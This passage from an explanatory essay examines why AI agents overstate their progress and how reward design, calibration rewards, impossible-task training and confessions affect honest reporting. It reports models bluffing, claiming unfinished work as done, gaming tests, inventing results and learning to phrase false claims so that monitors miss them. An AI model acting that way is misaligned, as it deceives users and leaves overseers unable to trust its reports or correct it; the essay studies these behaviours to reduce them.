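The evaluator ranks the agents in exactly the wrong order, but only because of its mistaken belief about clean logs. An evaluator who knew which agent hid errors would value that agent's logs at only 0.20 and rank it last. The theorem also doesn't establish which of the two faults an agent will have, so it shows how overstatement can arise but doesn't prove that it must.

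Training can also make failures harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the answers convinced more people without becoming more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming tasks. The study didn't test progress reports, but a similar change in them could make a penalty that worked at the start of training, like the one above, too small. If the share of missed failures rose from 40% to 64%, a false claim would earn 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28 points on average.

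### When a model learns to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested when a reward of this kind makes a model dishonest. In one task, a model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns *r* points if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* points without any check. Half of the functions contain a bug, and for those the answer "correct" is a bluff, much like an agent's report of "done" that nobody verifies.

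If the model finds a valid failing input in a share *p* of its attempts, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b*. Honesty should therefore survive when:

*pr*/*b* > 1

One of the models had a *p* of 0.735 before training. If a bluff earns 1 point, a confirmed bug must earn more than 1/0.735 = 1.36 points for that model.

Two effects complicate this rule. Learning to answer "correct" on working functions, where it is the right answer, also pushes the model towards "correct" on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov call this pull κ. A training step then increases honesty when *pr*/*b* > 1 + κ, with *p* weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both answers. The pull fades as the model's answers on working functions settle, so honesty can fall at first and then recover. The model also gets better at finding valid inputs, which raises *p*. A run that starts slightly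 below the threshold can therefore recover if *p* rises fast enough, before bluffs replace the honest attempts, which is the race the paper's title refers to.

They tested the simple rule in seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty did not collapse in any run that started with a ratio above 1. In six combinations, they found both a ratio at which honesty collapsed in every run and a higher one at which it survived in every run. The predicted threshold of 1 lay between these ratios in four combinations, and in the other two the range was slightly lower, at about 0.8 to 0.95. For both code models the range was wide, from 0.95 to 2.00, so the rule is better for choosing a safe reward than for finding the exact tipping point.

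A comparison with random rewards showed that checking attempts matters, as well as the average reward. In each of nine pairs of runs below the threshold, one run received *r* only for valid attempts, while the other received it at random, at a rate equal to the starting model's success rate. Five of the nine checked runs stayed honest or recovered, while all nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

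On the logic puzzles, the collapsed models still represented the right answer internally, so they were misreporting and had not lost the ability to judge. A simple classifier fitted to one model's activations before training could separate the two kinds of puzzle in ten collapsed versions of that model, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. However, the models were small, with up to 3.8 billion parameters, and gave single answers instead of working through long tasks.

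### Overstatement in deployed models

In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for why its o3 model sometimes made false claims about its actions or reported finishing tasks it had not finished. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because attempts that succeed at this earn a high reward. OpenAI added that a model may also pick up some deception from the text it is trained on before reinforcement learning.

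In OpenAI's tests, o3 gave deceptive responses in 47% of coding tasks with an obstacle, 61% of tasks with broken browsing tools and 87% of questions about a missing image. The rates were 17%, 11% and 9% for gpt-5-thinking, whose training added impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. This suggests that training affects the behaviour. But because OpenAI made both changes together, o3's higher rates could equally well be due to a shortage of impossible tasks in earlier training or to a faulty reward.

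Ryan Greenblatt argues more broadly in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that the models seek apparent success. He bases this mostly on long, difficult tasks given to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training, and thinks the behaviour comes mostly from learned habits and one-sided reasoning, not from a deliberate plan.

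Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can handle other work while it waits. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed trivially. In its report, the model described this as a way to stay compatible with older code. When asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not. Greenblatt also set up a harness that let the agent stop only after it output a sentence confirming that it had gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes output the sentence without having done so.

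Replies to Greenblatt's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong disagreed mainly about what caused the behaviour. An employee of an AI lab accepted the observations but argued that current models do not work out how training rewards them, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Another commenter thought Greenblatt had understated the problem, because everything in the post was consistent with models trying to do what training would reward. A third argued that many of the failures lie between dishonesty and lack of skill, and Greenblatt had also been unsure how to classify some of them.

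One commenter described a small experiment in which a model was trained to link words through common phrases. The model learned to get more reward by insisting that its phrases were common even when they weren't, and it usually didn't mention this in its reasoning. The experiment shows that a reward can teach a model to exaggerate, but not that this happened to Claude.

### What models believe about the check

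If rewards taught an agent to make false claims, it may make fewer of them when it expects someone to notice. Researchers tested this in 2026 by asking DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a chart program run in under 150 milliseconds and to mark its work as ready only if it succeeded. The official test of speed and output, however, was switched off.

In one run, the agent reached 143 milliseconds by changing how the charts looked. It noted in its reasoning that the official test would not catch this, and marked the work as ready. The researchers restarted the run many times from just before that decision. When they told the agent that the test was back on, the false submissions disappeared. Telling it that the test was still off had little effect, so mentioning the test does not alone explain the change. But this kind of cheating occurred in only 2 of 77 ordinary runs.

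A second run gave the opposite result. The timing tool was unreliable and had never shown a time below 150 milliseconds, but the agent estimated that the program would be fast enough on a quieter machine. In restarts of this run, it marked the work as ready 76% of the time with the test off and 96% of the time with the test back on. It reasoned that it could try again if the test failed. The false claim did not depend on escaping detection here, and looks more like a misjudgement, though a very one-sided one.

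On a programming exercise with a faulty test, the same model also cheated more under all-or-nothing scoring than under partial credit. This suggests that its behaviour depends on the expected score.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, clearly misreported what it had recognised. After it bypassed a required code check, the researchers asked whether the task was complete and correct. It noted a problem in its reasoning 92% of the time but disclosed one in its answer only 33% of the time. Such a contrast is not always visible. In the run with the unreliable timing tool, DeepSeek showed no plan to mislead in its reasoning, but it invented a benchmark result in 38 of 100 restarts, so misjudgement alone doesn't explain that run.

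### The evidence for plain error

Some false reports can be explained without rewards. The household agents that reported progress after handling the wrong object, or before meeting a required condition, may have misread the scene or the task.

Plain error can also produce a consistent bias. If 20% of an agent's actions fail without a warning and the agent notices only half of these failures, it will overstate the share of actions that worked by 10 percentage points, even if it reports exactly what it believes. It would rarely make the opposite mistake of thinking that a successful action had failed. Overstatement alone is therefore weak evidence that training rewarded it.

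But plain error is a poor explanation for an agent that reports a drug dose straight after its search returned "Dose found: None". It also doesn't fit models whose reasoning identifies a problem that their answers leave out. Skipped files are harder to classify, because Smyth and colleagues found that reports contradicted the record but did not establish why.

### Telling the explanations apart

A reader of the essay on Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. No single test does this reliably, but the explanations predict different results:

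| Test | The agent misjudges its work | Training rewarded false claims | Training lacked unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the agent the missing evidence before it reports | Fewer false claims | Little change | Little change |
| After the work ends, announce a check of the report | Little change | Fewer false claims | Little change |
| Ask directly what is unfinished | The agent repeats the error | The agent often admits the gap | The agent often admits the gap |
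| Examine failed runs in the training records | No higher scores for false claims | Higher scores for false claims than for admissions | Few failed runs |

The announcement has to come after the work, and the agent should have no further access to its tools. Otherwise it may check its work again and correct an honest mistake. A direct question can also lead the agent to think something is missing, so the tester should ask the same question after finished runs and count how often the agent reports a gap that doesn't exist.

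Existing results are mixed on whether agents recognise that their work is incomplete. Opus usually admitted incomplete work when Greenblatt asked, which suggests that it could recognise the problem. The agents in Wang and colleagues' tests repeated their false claims of completion in all 820 follow-ups, which better fits misjudgement or a different understanding of "complete".

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests the reward explanation more directly by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and measuring how its behaviour responds. Smyth and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to such beliefs, sometimes in ways that make them less honest. Training records would be the most direct evidence, but usually only the developer can examine them.

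### The same causes can produce understatement

An agent may report finished work as unfinished because it doesn't recognise that it has reached the goal, which may be what happened to the household agents that kept moving around after finishing.

Rewards can also teach a model to understate what it can do. In the mathematics task that Bottman and Oblomkov used, a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. The starting model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering should score better on average than "I don't know" as long as the penalty is below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3 points. With a penalty of 3, the model improved enough to keep answering. With a penalty of 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems and responded "I don't know" to the rest.

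Rewarding bug reports too heavily had a similar effect. When *pr*/*b* was 3, both code models got better at identifying buggy functions, but they also called about half of the working functions buggy.

The mix of training cases matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov trained one code model only on buggy functions. The model called 80% of working functions correct before this training and none after 30 steps. An agent rewarded for admitting failure on impossible tasks could similarly learn to report failure on tasks it had finished, if its training contained too few tasks that it could finish.

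None of this shows why gpt-6-astra missed so many completed telecom tasks or why Claude Opus 5 underrated its finished programs. The tests in the table would also help here. If gpt-6-astra still reported a repair as unfinished after seeing both the working connection and the customer's confirmation, missing evidence would be an unlikely cause. If it reported completion only after being told it would lose points for understatement, the reward explanation would become more plausible.

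## Training agents to report accurately

A developer who wants accurate reports has to reward accurate reporting as well as the result. *EnvOpt* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had to deliver audio clips. In two runs, the agent tried before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. It then apologised for the error in one run and claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. In both runs it later got permission and delivered them, so a grader that checked only the final state gave both the full reward.

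### A reward that favours the true probability

For a success forecast, the developer can use one minus the Brier score. If *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 30%:

| Stated chance | Reward if the run succeeds | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
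| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The agent gets the highest average reward by stating 30%, the true chance in the example. If the true chance is *p* and the agent states *c*, the average reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the agent's statement, and it is smallest when *c* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. A reward based on the absolute error, 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, where *Y* is the outcome (1 or 0), is not strictly proper. In the example, that reward averages 0.58 if the agent states 30% and 0.70 if it states 0%, so it would teach the agent to round its forecasts to 0% or 100%.

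If the developer uses the Brier reward alone, an agent can earn more by failing on purpose. It earns 1 every time if it fails deliberately and states 0%, while an honest attempt earns 0.79 on average. Adding 1 point for success removes this incentive, since the honest attempt then earns 0.30 + 0.79 = 1.09 on average. The reward for success must be at least as large as the reward for the forecast. If the developer doubled only the forecast reward, the honest attempt would earn 1.88 on average and deliberate failure would earn 2. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it has no lower limit. With that score and the same point for success, an honest attempt in this example would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while failing deliberately and stating 0% would earn 0.

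The same approach works for a reported percentage if an independent check supplies the true one:

reward = 1 − (reported progress − true progress)²

Suppose an agent estimates that it is equally likely to be 40% or 100% done, depending on whether its last change worked. Its mean reward is highest, at 0.91, if it reports the average, 70%. If it reports 100%, its mean reward is 0.82.

Other reward formulas bias the reports. With absolute error, the best report is the median, so an agent that is 60% sure it has finished, and otherwise expects to be 40% done, should report 100%, although its expected progress is 76%. *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which trains models to estimate progress on object-handling tasks from what they see, uses relative error. If that means the error divided by the true value, as it usually does, an agent that is equally likely to be 40% or 100% done earns the highest expected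 reward by reporting 40%. Such a reward teaches agents to understate their progress whenever they are unsure.

### Training on single answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved that adding the Brier term to a reward for correct answers favours giving the answer most likely to be right and stating an accurate confidence in it. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, and the rest lacked one or both.

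The table compares RLCR with training that rewarded only correct answers, and with a separate classifier that estimated confidence after that training:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
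| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the error was still 0.21, but the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as it did on familiar questions.

### Forecasts at every step of a run

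*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) adapts the Brier reward from single answers to long agent runs. Before each action takes effect, the agent states its confidence that the whole run will succeed. When the run ends, its result becomes the *Y* for every step, and each stated confidence gets its own reward. The method needs no labels beyond the result of each run, which training has to record anyway.

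Hathidara used a 7-billion-parameter model in three text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). The model first trained on recorded runs, with a further reward for choosing the recorded action. The AUROC of its confidence rose in all three environments, and the tenth of steps where it was most confident were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful run.

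However, the position of a step and the length of the agent's output also predict the result. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. Hathidara therefore compared the confidence with a forecast based on position and length alone:

| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
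| Position and length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Confidence after training, with position and length removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, the number of steps and words predicted the result better than the agent's confidence did. Training did help, because the values in the last row were close to 0.5 in every environment before training. The WebShop figures are the most impressive but are based on only about 20 successes.

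The exact formula for the confidence reward mattered little in WebShop. Six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without a confidence reward. Even the version based on absolute error reached 0.84, but a high AUROC doesn't show that the stated probabilities are accurate.

In a second experiment, the agent trained on live ALFWorld runs. Four versions of the reward all improved its forecasts, while a control that rewarded only the correct format did not:

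| | Untrained | Format reward only | Calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Average confidence, all steps | 47.5% | 47.4% | 8–16% |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success rate of the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |
| Share of runs that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |

Most of the fall in calibration error came from the agent learning how rarely runs succeed, since only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs. The rise in AUROC, which was much smaller, is better evidence that the agent learned to tell successful runs from failed ones.

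Part of the remaining overstatement probably came from the reward. One version of the reward added 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the agent's forecast. This small bonus for forecasts near 50% was meant to stop the agent from stating only 0% or 100%. With the bonus, an agent whose true chance is *p* gets the most reward on average by stating (*p* + 0.2)/1.4, which is 18% when *p* is 5.7%. The agent trained with that version stated 16% on average.

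Hathidara then separated two skills that the AUROC combines, recognising tasks the agent will usually fail and recognising which attempts at a given task are failing. Nearly all the gain was in recognising hard tasks. Among attempts at the same task, the AUROC in the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59–0.66 afterwards, and none of the direct comparisons showed an improvement. Those comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest improvement. The trained agent also recognised hard tasks earlier. In a test on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's top choice of forecast at the first step was always exactly 50%, whereas the trained agent's first forecast carried some information. A user could therefore send the hardest tasks to a person early, but would get little help choosing between two attempts at the same task.

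The evidence from other settings is weaker. In live TextWorld runs, the agent got better at telling apart early attempts at the same task, but Hathidara could not separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of better formatting. Live WebShop runs almost never succeeded, so they were inconclusive. In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be chance. Each version of the live reward also had only one training run.

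### Training on impossible tasks

Many false reports are statements about what the agent did, not numerical forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the more direct remedy mentioned earlier, which was to reward the model for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. Some were coding tasks that were far too large or that needed network access or hardware the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI switched off the browsing tool, made it return errors, or removed an image that the user had asked about.

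After this training, gpt-5-thinking was far less deceptive than o3 in OpenAI's tests. On coding tasks, the improvement held for 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle. But these tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside test of questions with no proper answer, the share the model declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. In a sample representing ordinary use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8% of o3's. This suggests that some of the benefit carried over, though about a fifth of the monitor's flags were wrong on OpenAI's own test data.

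OpenAI models released after the company introduced impossible-task training still made misleading reports in other situations. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, three GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of those runs and did not mention the gap in most of the rest. Smyth and colleagues tested no earlier OpenAI model, so the training may still have had some effect. But the results show that admitting failure when a tool breaks need not carry over to a feasible but tedious task, where the agent gets no signal that it has left something out.

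Training tasks could include less obvious failures. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a task in which the agent writes a small program and reports its test results. Every correct program passes 16 of the 17 visible tests and fails the last because that test's data is wrong. The agent gets the reward only if the code works, the tests are unchanged and the report matches the last test run, as recorded in a log the agent cannot edit. Before releasing the task, Ghosh checked that two honest solutions earned the full reward and that 22 scripted ways of cheating earned nothing. The published experiments measure existing models, so they don't show how much training on such tasks would help.

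### Rewarding a separate confession

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model gives its usual answer and then, on request, a second report called a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test loses no reward by confessing.

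OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 30% of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 15% of its violations.

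In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, which got worse according to a stronger evaluator, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. That may not hold for long agent runs, where the model has to review hundreds of actions to give an accurate account.

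Confessions work better against misreporting than against misjudgment. OpenAI found that almost all the violations that confessions missed came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. An agent that has lost track of which contracts it opened can't confess that it skipped some. The original answer can also remain false after a confession, so the harness has to request the confession and show it to the user. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

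### Learning progress from hindsight

An agent can often judge its progress at each step more easily once it knows how the run ended. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RePro, a training method based on this idea. The agent estimates its progress as a percentage at each step. After the run, it sees the whole transcript and the result, and estimates its progress at every step again. In addition to the task reward, it earns reward when its live estimates agree with the retrospective ones and when the retrospective ones rise from step to step. It loses reward if its first live estimate is above 0% or, in a successful run, if its last live estimate is below 100%.

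On WebShop, Ma and colleagues' method raised average task success by 8.98, 11.57 and 5.82 percentage points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively, compared with agents that stated their progress but earned no reward for it. Some of the gain came from a preliminary stage in which the agents learned from another model's examples. When the researchers kept that stage but dropped the progress rewards, the best success rates were about 5 to 7 points lower than with the full method.

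It is unknown whether RePro made progress reports more accurate, because the experiments had no independent measure of true progress. An agent whose live and later estimates are both 20 points too high gets the full reward for agreement. Ma and colleagues report that, with RePro, progress estimates for successful and failed runs differed by 6, 32 and 19 points for the three models, compared with less than 2 points without it. But the RePro figures are later estimates, which the agent made after learning the result. A fairer test would compare live estimates with and without RePro.

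Asking agents to estimate their progress can also lower task success. In an earlier test without any training, asking for an estimate before each action lowered it from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. Using the agent's stated progress directly as a reward encourages overstatement, and its effect on task success ranged from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 13.

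### When a penalty hides the problem

Many developers will prefer to penalise false reports when they catch them. Whether that makes honesty the better policy depends on how many reports they check. Suppose an honest report of partial work earns 0.3, an overstated report earns 0.9 if nobody catches it, and a caught one earns 0. If the developer checks a share *s* of reports and the check never fails, overstating earns 0.9(1 − *s*) on average. Honesty pays only when:

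0.9(1 − *s*) < 0.3, so *s* > 2/3

If the check detects only 80% of the overstated reports it examines, the developer has to check more than 83% of reports. If it detects fewer than two thirds, even checking every report is not enough. Either raising the reward for honest partial reports to 0.6 or deducting 0.9 for each caught report lowers the required share to one third.

The calculation assumes that the agent cannot make its overstatement harder to detect. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens if it can. In the model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that the monitor catches less often, or report that the task is impossible. Training makes a behaviour more common if it earns more reward than average.

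Withholding reward when a monitor catches a false claim can make an agent's false claims vaguer without making them rarer. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of blatant false claims and 30% of vaguer ones. If a caught claim earns 0 and an uncaught one earns about 1, however vague it is, blatant claims earn about 0.1 on average and vague ones about 0.7. On a task that the agent can't complete, admitting failure earns 0, so the agent gets the most reward by making vague false claims. As it switches from blatant claims to vague ones, flags fall by two thirds, and the developer may conclude that the problem is nearly solved. The penalty would stop false claims on such tasks only if the monitor caught almost all of the vague ones too.

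Rewarding honest admissions can work where the penalty fails, but the reward has to exceed what a hidden false claim earns, which is 0.7 in this example. A reward that large may also lead an agent to declare tasks impossible when it could have finished them, so the developer has to check some admissions and give no reward for false ones. The agent gives up on tasks it could do if there are too few checks, but too many lead an agent that is unsure whether a task is possible to return to hidden false claims, because its admission might turn out to be wrong. The right number of checks depends on how often the monitor misses hidden false claims, which the developer can't learn from the monitor's own flags.

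The timing of rewards for honesty also matters. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network trained on many tasks, hidden cheating often persisted until training ended if a reward for admissions was introduced together with the penalty. Rewarding admissions from the start prevented this in nearly all runs. Experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov also support rewarding honesty generously at first. On their harder logic puzzles, they first rewarded a small model only for answers it could prove, then switched to a reward that normally taught it to bluff. In three runs, by the end of training, the model answered honestly on 78–82% of the puzzles where it could have bluffed, compared with 20–47% without the first stage.

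A developer can also remove the reward for false claims, for example by using a grader that counts the contracts an agent opened. An agent that falsely claims to have reviewed every contract then gets no reward for the claim, whether or not a monitor notices it. Hochberg finds that this never favours concealment in the model, although developers can fix only the flaws they know about.

Hochberg's conditions follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has tested them in the training of a language model. The same paper provides some contrary evidence by reanalysing published training runs that used penalties based on a deception detector. Coding models in these runs could pass a visible test while failing hidden ones. The share of runs with a large gap between visible and hidden results fell from 72% without a penalty to 14% with the strongest one. Penalties may well reduce the behaviour,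 so the concern is more about how developers verify the reduction. Of 67 runs in which two versions of the detector's score were low, 33 still had a gap of more than 10 percentage points. According to Hochberg, OpenAI does not change the rewards of training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, to avoid teaching its models to evade those monitors.

### Tests for a trained model

A developer should compare the model before and after training, on runs and with checks that were not used in training. The model may have learned to satisfy the particular checks that supplied its reward.

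The comparison should include kinds of tasks that were absent from training. For example, a model trained on tasks with broken tools should also be tested on long file reviews. If its reports become more accurate only on tasks with broken tools, users should not trust its other reports any more than before.

Training may also lead an agent to leave out unfinished work instead of admitting to it. Suppose that, of 100 incomplete runs before training, 50 ended with a false claim, 30 with no mention of the unfinished work and 20 with an admission. If the numbers after training are 10, 70 and 20, false claims have fallen by 80%, but users learn about unfinished work no more often than before. The number to track is the share of incomplete runs that end with an admission. With about 90 incomplete runs from each version of the model, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a change in this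 share from 30% to 50%, or the reverse.

Tests need to include many tasks that the agent can finish, so that they can detect understatement introduced by training. A model that always admits failure would look perfect if it were tested only on impossible tasks. In Hathidara's live experiment, two versions of the reward produced some understatement. In the first three steps, the agents stated 10–11% confidence on average, although nearly 20% of those steps belonged to runs that succeeded. The same agents were still slightly overconfident across all steps, so an overall average would have hidden the problem. A smaller reward for honesty can avoid it. Bottman and Oblomkov made code models too suspicious of working functions by rewarding honest bug reports three times as much as bluffing. When the reward for honest reports was only twice as large, the models recognised working functions about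 as often as before training.

A drop in the number of tasks the agent completes is the hardest effect to test for reliably. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 65% takes about 1,400 independent runs of each version, though fewer if both attempt the same tasks. A developer who finds no significant difference in 100 runs can rule out only a large drop.

### Training compared with correcting afterwards

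Recalibration needs about 100 checked runs and no access to the model, and a team can undo it at any time. Training needs that access and far more data. Hathidara's live training used 2,880 runs (120 rounds of 24) for each version of the reward. Most teams use models that someone else trains, so they can only choose a model and correct its reports.

When the main fault is a steady bias, recalibration is the better first step. Much of the improvement in Hathidara's agent came from lowering its confidence to match its low success rate, which a fitted curve could have done with far fewer runs. Similarly, Damani and colleagues found that on familiar questions a separate classifier was nearly as accurate as the model they trained with RLCR, although it required running a second large model.

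Training is more useful for faults that a correction can't fix. It raised the AUROC in both studies, which a logistic curve can't do. It can also teach an agent to report that it left six contracts unopened, information that a curve can't add. Everyone who uses the model then benefits without keeping their own track record.

Training an agent to report accurately carries different risks from correcting its reports afterwards. A bad correction gives the wrong number, but the original report is still available for comparison. Bad training can change how the agent works, make it claim failure on finished tasks, or teach it to phrase false claims so that monitors miss them. In the mathematics experiments by Damani and colleagues, a version of the model first trained on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell significantly.

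The two methods also work together, provided that training comes first and the team then fits a new curve to the trained model's reports.
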